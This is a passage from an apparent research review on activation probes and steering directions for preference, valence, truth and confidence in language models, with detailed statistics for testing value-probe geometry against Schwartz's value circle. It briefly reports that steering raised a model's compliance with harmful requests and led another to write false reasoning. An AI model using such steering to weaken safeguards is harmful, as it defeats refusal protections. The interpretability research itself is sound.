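The prompt was still in the context after they moved it, so that test adds little evidence. Training included no persona prompts, which makes the compliance explanation less likely, but a compliance feature could still have correlated with the Assistant's preferences.

A related reading, that the direction may track willingness to carry out any request, is harder to dismiss. Steering all tokens upwards raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering them downwards cut its compliance with harmless ones from 100% to 70%. Gilg and colleagues reply that strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma refuse work as beneath it, which looks more like a stance than obedience. But every option in their experiments is a request, so preferring a task and being willing to do it are nearly the same thing. Separating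 them requires options that the model isn't asked to carry out, such as pieces of news.

### Holding every word fixed

Steering one task's tokens could also just make the model more likely to name that task next, whether or not it prefers it. Asking which task to avoid can test this, because the model should become less likely to name a task if steering makes it favour that task. Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked such a question in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, and their experiment also avoids the problem of persona prompts changing the text.

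Researchers computed a valence direction, roughly the mean activation on passages about states such as contentment and relief minus the mean on passages about distress and dread. A model then described two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each without steering. The researchers ran the same text through the model again, adding the direction only at tokens about one zone. They turned steering off before asking the model where it wanted to continue. The text was the same in all conditions, so only the keys and values stored from earlier tokens could make the choice differ.

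In five of seven open models, positive steering clearly shifted the choice towards the steered zone and negative steering shifted it away. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect in all five. Directions for size, speed, and indoor or outdoor scenes had smaller effects at the same strength. The effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, even though Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices almost completely. A direction for pleasant passages and one fitted to choices may therefore be quite different, though the two teams also steered at different layers and in different settings.

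Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the passages so that a character named Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The models also predicted that a stranger who had visited neither zone would favour the positively steered one. The direction therefore seems to mark a place as good for anyone rather than record the model's own preference.

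### Good and true

A direction that encodes "good" may also encode "true". In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". At layer 28, the first principal component of the last-token activations accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

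They repeated the procedure on two other tasks, judging whether a word was positive or negative and judging whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. They then scored each task's activations along two directions, the one found for that task and the one found from the value statements. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96 for words and 0.995 for letters. They therefore proposed that a single "valence-assent axis" represents both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true.

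The direction vectors are less similar than the scores they produce, correlating at only 0.56 for words and 0.64 for letters in the supplementary results. Even perpendicular directions can produce identical scores. For example, if the activation is (1, 1) for every "right" answer and (−1, −1) for every "wrong" answer, the scores along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same. Tasks with two possible answers produce roughly this kind of data.

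Interventions give better evidence of a shared component. Steering along the direction from the value statements made Qwen more likely to call news headlines positive. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Steering also changed factual answers, and the model wrote false reasoning to support them. For example, it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet because "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

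"Assent" describes the axis better than "truth" because, in seven of the eight models, scores along it predicted the model's own answers about letter order better than they predicted the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.999 for the model's own answers and 0.72 for the correct ones.

The preference probe similarly gives true statements higher scores than false ones on average. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen to say 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could judge correctly. The average scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow normal distributions, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

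The gap between true and false statements could reflect a preference, since an assistant trained to be honest may prefer saying true things. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap went from +1.9 to −1.84. A fixed truth detector could not produce that reversal, but a representation of what the current persona would assert could, even without a preference.

### Good and likely to succeed

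Jiang and colleagues' value axis concerns a third sense of "good", whether the model's current attempt is going well. They built it from conversations in which an assistant discovers a hidden rule. On 25 held-out rules, the axis separated, with an AUROC above 0.95, text from before and after the rule was satisfied.

They then asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers to 455 competition mathematics questions were correct. Activations lay further along the axis when the reply was "yes" than when it was "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does more than detect "yes". Activations on the last ten tokens before the reply already separated confident cases from unconfident ones, with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering activations up the axis made Qwen more likely to say that an unfinished solution would succeed, and made its code shorter, with fewer comments.

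To compare confidence with preference, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word from a list. In the model's reply, the preferred word had the highest score on the value axis in 36% of trials after training, up from 21% before. In the user's prompt, where the model had not yet picked anything, the rate rose only from 19% to 20% in the ten copies they checked.

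A second direction from the same conversations behaved more like a preference. It is the difference between activations on the first whole paragraph written after positive feedback and those on the paragraph before it. After training, the preferred word scored higher on this direction in both the prompt and the reply. Adding the direction to a word in the original Qwen's prompt raised how often it picked that word from 38% to 44%, while adding the value axis gave no increase. The same dataset yielded one direction for how good an option is and another for how well the model is doing, depending on which tokens the researchers subtracted.

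Preference and confidence are connected. When the trained copies had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident. But a researcher shouldn't read the value axis as a measure of preference. Among real chatbot prompts, it was highest for requests to extract data into a fixed format and lowest for questions such as "is Taiwan China?". Qwen may expect to do well at extracting data without liking it.

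### Convergent and discriminant tests

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires. They look for convergent evidence, meaning that different measures of one trait agree, and discriminant evidence, meaning that a measure of one trait does not track other traits. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to an activation direction for good and bad outcomes.

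In their text maze, an unavoidable wind carried the player onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. They computed a difference in means from conversations that reported the result as a number and tested it on conversations that reported it in a sentence. To measure the agreement, they calculated how much of the direction's advantage over chance survived:

retained = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

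In Qwen3-4B, the direction retained (0.648 − 0.5)/(0.670 − 0.5) = 0.87 of its above-chance AUROC, and it retained at least as much in the other three models. The direction had passed a convergent test, though its AUROC was fairly low to begin with.

For the discriminant test, the researchers varied whether a message had announced the wind three steps earlier. They kept the outcome and its report the same, so a direction for the outcome alone should have worked equally well with or without the announcement. A direction fitted on announced winds had an AUROC of 0.830 on announced winds but 0.580 on unannounced ones, keeping only 0.24 of its margin above chance. When the researchers swapped a good announcement for a bad one in a finished transcript, the average scores for good and bad outcomes changed places. The direction therefore depended heavily on what the model had been told to expect.

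Convergent tests for a preference probe need a second measure of the same preference. A researcher who trained the probe on pairwise choices can test it on ratings, on questions about what to avoid, or on which tasks the model abandons early. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* compared independent measures of what seems good or bad for a model and found that they agreed more closely in larger models. Agreement alone cannot show which trait the measures track, because a general sense of "good" could drive all of them.

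Discriminant tests need examples in which preference and rival explanations, such as the text's topic, predict different probe readings. Researchers should label options as liked based on the model's measured choices, not their own guesses.

| Rival | Examples that separate it from preference |
|---|---|
| Topic | One task under instructions to like it and to dislike it |
| Truth | True statements the model avoids making, and false ones it readily makes, as in a fairy tale |
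| Confidence | Easy tasks the model avoids and hard ones it picks |
| Sentiment | Sad texts it chooses to write and cheerful ones it avoids |
| Compliance | Outcomes that nobody asks the model to bring about |

Suppose a probe's average scores are 2.0 for liked easy tasks, 1.4 for liked hard ones, 0.2 for disliked easy ones and −0.4 for disliked hard ones. Liking raises the score by 1.8 and ease raises it by 0.6. The probe mainly follows preference, but confidence, which ease stands in for here, has a third as much influence. If the liked tasks had all been easy and the disliked ones hard, the researcher couldn't have separated the two effects. The researcher should also run a text-encoder probe on the same examples and compare the sizes of the effects as well as their signs.

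Sentiment is a particular concern when comparing the directions for ten values with Schwartz's circle. Suppose the ten values are unrelated, but texts about five of them, including benevolence and universalism, sound good, while texts about the other five, including power, sound bad. If sentiment contributes as much to each direction as the value itself does, then subtracting the average direction leaves a cosine of 0.47 between benevolence and universalism and −0.58 between benevolence and power. Schwartz's theory predicts the same signs, but here they come entirely from a single good–bad axis. Using equal numbers of texts that praise and condemn each value would remove most of this effect.

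## Measuring the fit between probe directions and the target

Comparing the directions of ten value probes with the value circle takes seven steps:

1. Estimate one direction for each value, using the same method, layer and tokens.
2. Check that each direction stays much the same when the texts change.
3. Decide whether to subtract the average direction.
4. Choose an inner product, the rule that defines the angle between two directions.
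5. Build the similarity matrix.
6. Compute its fit with the target.
7. Test that fit by relabelling the values.

The third and fourth steps can change which pairs look most alike, so the researcher should settle both before computing the fit.

### Checking that the directions are stable

A value direction is estimated from a limited number of texts, and noise in the estimate shrinks its cosines with other directions towards zero. To measure the noise, the researcher randomly splits each value's texts into two halves, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between the two directions.

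A simple model shows how noise affects the similarity matrix. Suppose that the true direction has length 1 and that each estimate adds independent noise of squared length q. Two separate estimates of the same direction then have a cosine of about

r = 1 / (1 + q)

which is the direction's reliability. For two different values,

expected cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

If the true cosine is 0.5 and each direction has a reliability of 0.64, the researcher will measure about 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 0.64 recovers the true cosine.

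Each half has only half the texts, so the squared length of its noise is twice as large. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the cosine h between the halves into the reliability of the direction from all the texts:

r = 2h / (1 + h)

Halves with a cosine of 0.47 therefore give a reliability of 0.64.

When all ten directions are equally reliable, noise shrinks every cosine by the same factor on average, which does not affect a correlation with the target. Uneven reliability distorts the correlation more because it shrinks some cosines more than others. Achievement and power, for example, are neighbours with a predicted cosine of 0.81. If achievement has a reliability of 0.9 and power only 0.3, their measured cosine will be about 0.42, compared with 0.73 for two neighbours that both have a reliability of 0.9. The correction also assumes that the noise in different directions is unrelated. A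 shared pool of neutral texts breaks this assumption, because an error in its mean enters all ten directions and raises all their cosines.

The choice of estimator can greatly affect reliability. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the data into halves that share no topics and estimates a direction from each half, using both differences in means and logistic regression weights. On English text in one model, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for logistic regression weights. On Yoruba text, the cosines were 0.11 and −0.02, so neither estimator gave a stable direction to compare with a target. The comparison used one layer and one penalty for each case, and other settings might narrow the gap between the estimators.

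Bootstrapping is an alternative to split halves. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 training pairs for each moral foundation. He drew 32 pairs from them with replacement, retrained the probe, and measured the cosine between its direction and the original one. He repeated this 200 times and counted a direction as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8.

That threshold is lenient because each resample comes from the same pairs as the original direction and shares its noise. For a difference in means, even a direction that is pure noise would have an average bootstrap cosine of about 0.71. An average of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44. At that reliability, the measured cosine between neighbours on the ten-value circle would be 0.36 instead of 0.81. Retrained probes may not match these figures exactly, but they have the same problem.

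Estimating a direction from more texts makes it more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs. On most of its 36 datasets, the cosine between the two was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. A cosine of 0.9 with a nearly noise-free reference implies a reliability of about 0.8.

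### What subtracting the average creates

When a researcher compares every value with neutral text, the resulting directions share a component. Centring, which means subtracting the average direction from each one, removes this component but also creates negative cosines between directions.

After centring, the k directions add up to zero. If they all have length a, the squared length of their sum is

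0 = ka² + k(k − 1)a²c

where c is the average cosine over all pairs. Therefore

c = −1 / (k − 1)

The average is −0.11 for ten values, −0.20 for six and −1 for two. It is usually close to these figures even if the lengths differ.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) notes that negative correlations between opposed values, such as conformity and self-direction, are important in Schwartz's account of value conflict. A researcher who centres the directions and then finds negative cosines may take them as evidence of conflict, but centring ten unrelated directions would also produce negative cosines.

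Brain imaging researchers have made the same mistake. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. After they subtracted the average response, the correlation was exactly −1, as it always is with two conditions. They also point out that centring can change which pairs of conditions look most similar, especially if some conditions vary much more than others.

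Suppose ten value directions are at right angles to each other, but the one for power is three times as long as the rest. After centring, power has a cosine of −0.30 with every other value, while the others have cosines of −0.02 with each other. Power looks opposed to the other values only because its texts express it more strongly. Scaling all directions to length 1 before centring prevents this, though it also enlarges the noise in weak directions.

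Garrido and colleagues recommend against centring in most analyses. With value probes, however, uncentred cosines may all include a large shared component, so it is better to report the matrix both with and without centring. The centred matrix can show which values are relatively close or far apart, but a claim that two values point in opposite directions requires a negative cosine before centring.

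### Choosing an inner product

The ordinary dot product is only one way to define an angle. A more general inner product is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The dot product is the case in which M is the identity matrix.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that training does not determine which M is right. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation λ and that token's output vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all predictions unchanged but generally changes the angles between concepts.

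They therefore proposed a causal inner product, which puts two concepts at right angles if one can vary without the other. Male or female and English or French are such a pair, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. On the assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrived at

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The derivation leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and they set them all to 1 without a principled reason. In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were then nearly at right angles. Many of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb forms or language pairs.

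Changing M can change how two values appear to relate. In the earlier example where sentence length moved both coordinates, the mean differences for universalism and power are at right angles. But with the inverse covariance as M, their cosine is −0.8, so the two values look strongly opposed.

In a real model the error may go the other way. The blog post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applies this kind of transformation to joy and sadness and finds them nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories of randomly chosen objects and untrained output vectors gave similar results. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so right angles are weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts. For the value circle, an inner product that pushes most pairs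 towards right angles could hide real opposition.

Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers, where most value probes operate. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product for activations by requiring the basic units of the representation to be at right angles. If a researcher chose an inner product by requiring certain pairs of values to be at right angles, the cosines of those pairs could no longer count as evidence.

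Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that whether cosines are meaningful also depends on where the researcher records the activations. In standard attention, one can transform the queries with any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, which changes the cosines among the keys but not the model's behaviour. This transformation leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there. But only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines. If researchers treated every invertible transformation as a mere change of description, they could give ten independent directions any arrangement and could make no claim about a circle. Yao and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which changes they treat as irrelevant, and to show that a geometry recurs across training runs before generalising beyond one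 trained model.

The ordinary dot product is a reasonable main choice of inner product for value directions in the residual stream. Repeating the analysis with the inner product defined by the inverse covariance of the activations shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Correlating two matrices

The comparison should use each pair of values once and leave out the diagonal. Every value has a similarity of 1 with itself in both matrices, so including the diagonal creates agreement between the matrices. Ten directions at right angles to one another would then have a correlation of 0.47 with the ten-value circle.

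A linear (Pearson) correlation compares the sizes of the entries, while a rank (Spearman) correlation compares only their ranking. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations for comparing brain activity with theories, because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relationship. Rank correlations suit the value circle for the same reason, since Schwartz's theory does not specify how large a cosine should be.

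Tied entries need care. A grouping predicts only two levels of similarity, within groups and across groups, so most of its entries are tied. In simulations by Nili and colleagues, Spearman correlations ranked two simple groupings above the more detailed structure that had generated the data. They recommend Kendall's tau-a for such comparisons:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs of entries

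A pair of entries agrees if its order is the same in both matrices. Tied pairs count as neither agreements nor disagreements, but they stay in the denominator, so the score cannot reach 1 when the target has many ties.

### The order test

Hubert and Arabie's 1987 order test counts how many of a theory's predictions hold in the data. A circle of six values has 6 neighbouring pairs, 6 pairs two steps apart and 3 opposite pairs. Each neighbouring pair should be more similar than each two-step pair (36 predictions) and each opposite pair (18), and each two-step pair should be more similar than each opposite pair (18). *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents’ vocational interests* uses these 72 predictions to test whether six types of vocational interest form a circle. A circle of ten values gives 800 predictions.

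The result is the correspondence index,

CI = (predictions met − predictions violated) / all predictions

which is 1 if the data meet every prediction and 0 if they meet as many as they violate. It is tau-a without the target's ties in the denominator. *RTHORR* (2023), a package for the statistical language R, computes it, with ready-made predictions for six and eight items.

The index does not use the sizes of the cosines, but it still compares pairs from different parts of the circle, so unequal spacing can cause violations. A researcher who expects unequal spacing can keep only the predictions in which one arc contains the other. For example, the arc from power to tradition contains the arc from power to security, so power should be more similar to security than to tradition.

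### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes analysis compares two maps instead of two matrices. The researcher reduces the value directions to points on a plane, usually by finding the two dimensions along which they vary most. The measured points form a matrix X with one row per value, and the target points form a matrix Y. After moving both maps to the origin and scaling each so that its squared coordinates sum to 1, one finds the rotation or reflection Q and the scale s that minimise

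|Y − sXQ|²

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives Q = UVᵀ. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two singular values in Σ, then s = σ₁ + σ₂, and the fit is

R² = (σ₁ + σ₂)²

The remainder, 1 − R², is the disparity.

A small set of directions can fit a circle well by chance. Four mutually perpendicular directions have no circular order, but on a random plane they fit a circle of four values with an average R² of 0.58. For ten directions, the average is 0.17. Small errors in order also lower R² only slightly, and a perfect ten-value circle with two neighbours swapped still scores 0.93. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* sensibly compares its scores with those for random perpendicular directions and for shuffled value labels. Researchers should also report how much of the variation between directions the plane captures, because a plane that shows a neat circle may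 capture little of it.

If the target is a circle, the order test checks the theory's claim most directly, and a Procrustes map helps show which value is out of place. For a grouping, it is enough to use either tau-a or the average similarity within groups minus the average across groups. A utility scale needs no similarity matrix, because the researcher can correlate the probe's scores with the utilities of new options. Each unrelated option then counts as a separate observation.

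### Why the values must be relabelled

Twenty values make 190 pairs, but the cosines for those pairs all come from the same 20 directions. If the power direction is badly estimated, all 19 cosines that involve it are wrong. The usual p-value for a correlation is calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent observations, so it is invalid here and often far too small.

A relabelling test, or Mantel test, keeps the dependence intact. The researcher moves whole values to new places, reordering the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way, and computes the fit again. The p-value is

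p = relabellings that fit at least as well / all relabellings

with the original labelling counted in both numbers. If there are too many to try, a random sample is enough. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) applies this test with a Spearman correlation to two distance matrices.

The number of distinct relabellings limits how small p can be. Six values have 720 relabellings, but rotating or reflecting a circle does not change it, so only 720/12 = 60 are distinct. In general, n values have (n − 1)!/2 distinct circular orders.

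| Target | Distinct arrangements | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 4 values | 3 | 0.33 |
| Circle of 5 | 12 | 0.083 |
| Circle of 6 | 60 | 0.017 |
| Circle of 8 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
| Circle of 10 | 181,440 | 0.000006 |
| 6 values in two groups of 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 values in two groups of 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With four or five values, even a perfect circle cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With six, the predicted order has to be among the best 3 of 60 circular orders. With ten, it has to be among the best 9,072 of 181,440, which leaves much more room for noise. Nili and colleagues advise at least seven items for any relabelling test, and their toolbox requires 20.

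Research on vocational interests provides two examples with six items. *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students* reports a correspondence index of 0.81 and a p-value of 0.017, the lowest possible with six items. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, language models rated 1,636 Chinese occupations on the same six types. As the theory predicts, the average correlation fell with distance, from 0.09 for neighbouring types to −0.08 for types two steps apart and −0.33 for opposite types. The index was 0.65, but the p-value was 0.136, meaning that about 8 of the 60 possible orders fitted at least as well.

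### What a significant result means

A relabelling test can show that the values are not interchangeable, but not what makes them differ. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated two unrelated variables at 50 places on a map, each varying smoothly from place to place. At the strongest smoothness, a relabelling test meant to give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%, and up to 55% with 200 places. Relabelling destroyed the smoothness of one variable, so the relabelled data were a poor model of what chance could produce.

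Value texts may have a similar structure if their vocabulary changes gradually around the circle. Researchers might try to correct for this by adding word overlap as a third matrix, but the three-matrix version of the test failed almost as badly in the simulations.

The target must also come from different data than the probes. PRIMER-e's *RELATE hypothesis test*, a guide to statistical software for ecologists, warns against testing two matrices derived from the same data. If the target recorded how often two values appear in the same text, and the probes were trained on those same texts, some agreement would be guaranteed.

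Relabelling tests the null hypothesis that neither the circle nor a rival, such as two clusters, is related to the data, so it cannot show which fits better. To compare them, the researcher can resample the texts, recompute all the directions and count how often the circle fits better. Nili and colleagues caution that simple bootstrap tests are slightly optimistic. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) presents newer methods for brain data that use cross-validation to prevent overfitting to particular people or conditions.

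A noise ceiling estimates the best fit that the true structure could achieve with data of this quality. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* estimates it by computing a similarity matrix from each half of the data, correlating the two matrices, applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the correlation and taking the square root. If the half matrices correlate at 0.6, the formula gives 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A fit of 0.5 would then leave much of the stable structure unexplained, but it would be nearly as good as the data allow if the ceiling were 0.55.

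### A six-value example

Suppose that a researcher specifies a circle of self-direction, hedonism, power, security, tradition and benevolence, in that order. The opposite pairs are self-direction and security, hedonism and tradition, and power and benevolence. At a layer chosen by the probes' accuracy, the differences in means have these invented cosines:

| | Hedonism | Power | Security | Tradition | Benevolence |
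|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Hedonism | | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Power | | | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Security | | | | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Tradition | | | | | 0.46 |

For every value, the directions from two halves of the texts have a cosine of 0.67, so the reliability is 0.80. Correcting for noise means dividing each entry by 0.80, which raises the entry for benevolence and self-direction from 0.56 to 0.70. Dividing every entry by the same number does not change the fit.

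Before centring, no cosine is negative. Each direction has an average cosine of 0.32 with the other five, so if all the directions are equally long, centring changes every entry c to (c − 0.433)/0.567. Eleven of the 15 entries become negative, and the cosine between power and benevolence falls from 0.08 to −0.62. The 15 entries now average −0.20, which is the average that centring forces on six values. The researcher can say that power and benevolence are the least similar pair, but not that the model represents them as opposites. Centring doesn't change the order of the entries, so the order test gives the same result with or without it.

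The matrix meets 69 of the 72 predictions. Security is closer to benevolence (0.40) than to power (0.29), which violates one prediction. Hedonism and benevolence, only two steps apart, are less similar than two of the opposite pairs, which violates two more. The correspondence index is (69 − 3)/72 = 0.92. The correlation with the cosine target is 0.83 using the raw values and 0.87 using their ranks.

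None of the other 59 orders fits as well by any of these measures. The second-best order by linear correlation swaps security and tradition and reaches 0.69. The p-value is therefore 1/60, or 0.017. The ordinary formula for a correlation of 0.83 across 15 pairs would give about 0.0001. If the researcher had tried four layers and reported the best, a standard correction would multiply 0.017 by four, and the result would no longer be significant.

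The rival target puts self-direction, hedonism and power in one cluster and the other three values in another. Its correlation with the matrix is 0.67, lower than the circle's 0.83. The two targets differ most clearly on the nine pairs that span the clusters. The two-cluster target predicts that all nine are about equally similar, while the circle predicts that benevolence and self-direction, and power and security, are the most similar because they are neighbours. These pairs do have the two highest cosines, 0.56 and 0.29, but the next is 0.23, so noise could easily have put power and security second. The six directions follow the predicted order, but the case for a circle over two clusters rests mainly on the similarity of benevolence and self-direction. The researcher should check that this cosine stays high with new texts before relying on it, and then add the remaining four values.

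## Testing whether the shape belongs to the values and whether the model uses it

Ten value directions can pass a relabelling test for the value circle even when something other than the values produces the fit. Neighbouring values may share vocabulary, a single good–bad axis may split the values into two groups, or the texts may vary in some other way, such as formality, that happens to follow the circle. Even if the circle does come from the values, it may not influence what the model writes. These possibilities need different tests.

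### Simpler structures that resemble the circle

The cheapest test is to correlate the similarity matrix with rival targets as well as with the circle. Some simple structures match an equally spaced circle of ten values surprisingly well:

| Rival structure | Correlation with the circle | Where the predictions differ most |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps: self-direction to power, and security to universalism | 0.52 | Neighbours in different camps, such as power and security |
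| The four higher-order groups in no particular order, with hedonism under openness | 0.56 | Neighbours in different groups, such as tradition and benevolence |
| A line from self-direction to universalism, with similarity falling by the same amount at every step | 0.52 | Self-direction and universalism |
| The same line, with every step multiplying similarity by 0.6 | 0.80 | Self-direction and universalism |

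The line fits so well because 35 of the 45 pairs are the same number of steps apart on the line as on the circle. The distance between self-direction and universalism changes most, since they are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the line. If their cosine is low, the values probably form a line, however well the whole matrix fits the circle.

A good–bad axis can split the values into two camps, and any split into two runs of five adjacent values gives a correlation of 0.52. Because a circle has a second dimension that an axis lacks, the researcher can estimate the good–bad axis from separate texts, remove it from the ten directions and examine what is left. If the axis runs from power to universalism, a perfect circle loses half its variance, and the rest still separates openness values from conservation values. If the model represents only good and bad, only noise remains.

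Yeste and Rosso ran such a comparison with a decoder that chooses among a text classifier's labels. The decoder rewards pairs of values within two steps of each other on the circle of 19 and penalizes pairs at least eight steps apart. Their measure of inconsistency with Schwartz's theory fell from 0.5634 to 0.5480 with the true circle, but only to 0.5625 with a shuffled circle and 0.5628 with co-occurrence distances.

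The true circle had an advantage because the cost measure uses that same circle. The decoder changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences and left accuracy the same, so the result is weak evidence that the values people express in text follow Schwartz's order. The result also concerns a classifier's labels, not activations. Researchers who probe activations can still copy the design by running the same procedure with the true circle, a shuffled circle and a co-occurrence matrix.

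### Shared vocabulary

Texts about tradition and conformity may both mention elders, duty and respect. To see how much of the fit such words could explain, the researcher builds a third matrix that records the overlap in vocabulary between every pair of values. The partial correlation is then

(r_pc − r_pw·r_cw) / √((1 − r_pw²)(1 − r_cw²))

where r_pc is the correlation between the probe matrix and the circle, r_pw between the probe matrix and word overlap, and r_cw between the circle and word overlap. If these are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.25/0.62 = 0.40.

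This figure is only a rough guide. A count of shared words misses synonyms, so some of the effect of vocabulary remains after the correction. The correction can also remove too much, because values with related meanings tend to share words. Guillot and Rousset's simulations showed that the p-values of three-matrix tests are unreliable.

The researcher can also repeat the embedding-layer control. If directions from averaged word embeddings fit the circle as well as those from layer 12, the layers in between have not improved the fit. A better test is to collect texts in which neighboring values on the circle have different topics and opposing values share one. For example, benevolence texts could be about hospitals, while universalism and power texts are both about trade. If the circle still appears in such data, it is unlikely to come from shared topic words.

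### Arcs and waves from smooth data

Maps of value directions can show a curve that the data do not contain. If the values lie on a line and similarity fades with distance, the first principal component runs from one end of the line to the other. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a plot of the two shows an arc, which statisticians call a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyses this effect for multidimensional scaling, the method behind most of the early maps of human values.

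Waves can appear in the same way. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that principal component analysis finds in data without any oscillation. They can come from noise, smooth change over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the slowest waves explain the most variance.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts cause this. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and is early by a small amount τ_i. Its response is approximately

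a_i·z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i·z(t) + a_i·τ_i·z′(t)

The slope z′(t) rises and then falls below zero, and it appears as a second component even though there is only one kind of response. Similar artefacts have misled geneticists, because when nearby populations resemble each other, principal component maps show periodic shapes that obscure the traces of particular migrations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) therefore built the similarity of neighbours into the model in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*.

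A relabelling test does not detect a horseshoe, because the order of the values along it is real. The variances of the components are more informative. On an equally spaced circle, the first two components have equal variance and each completes one full wave. On a line, the first completes only about half a wave and has more variance than the second.

It also helps to look for details that smoothness would not produce. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examined a network trained on nuclear physics and found that its representations of proton number split into odd and even groups, which a smooth trend cannot explain. For the value circle, the equivalent detail is the high similarity between universalism and self-direction that closes the circle.

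### Circles that come from the statistics of text

Some circles in language models have a known source. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months from how often words appear near each other. They start from

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j))

where P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. Simple word embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

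In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the number of months between them. Each row of M is then roughly the row above it, shifted by one place. The principal components of such a matrix are sines and cosines, so a month at angle θ in the year has the vector

(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …)

The first two numbers trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. If co-occurrence fades exponentially, a_n² is proportional to 1/(1 + (πσn)²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades, with the year scaled to length 2. With σ = 1, the circle has 3.7 times the variance of the first ripple. For sequences that do not repeat, such as the years of a century, the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings and in a large language model.

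They then deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the matrix. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, because how often other words appear with each month depends on the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

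*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains such shapes without using word statistics. It assumes that each value of a concept has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. A repeating concept must then form a loop, and an open sequence an open curve. If cosine similarity also falls as the distance between nearby values grows, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept.

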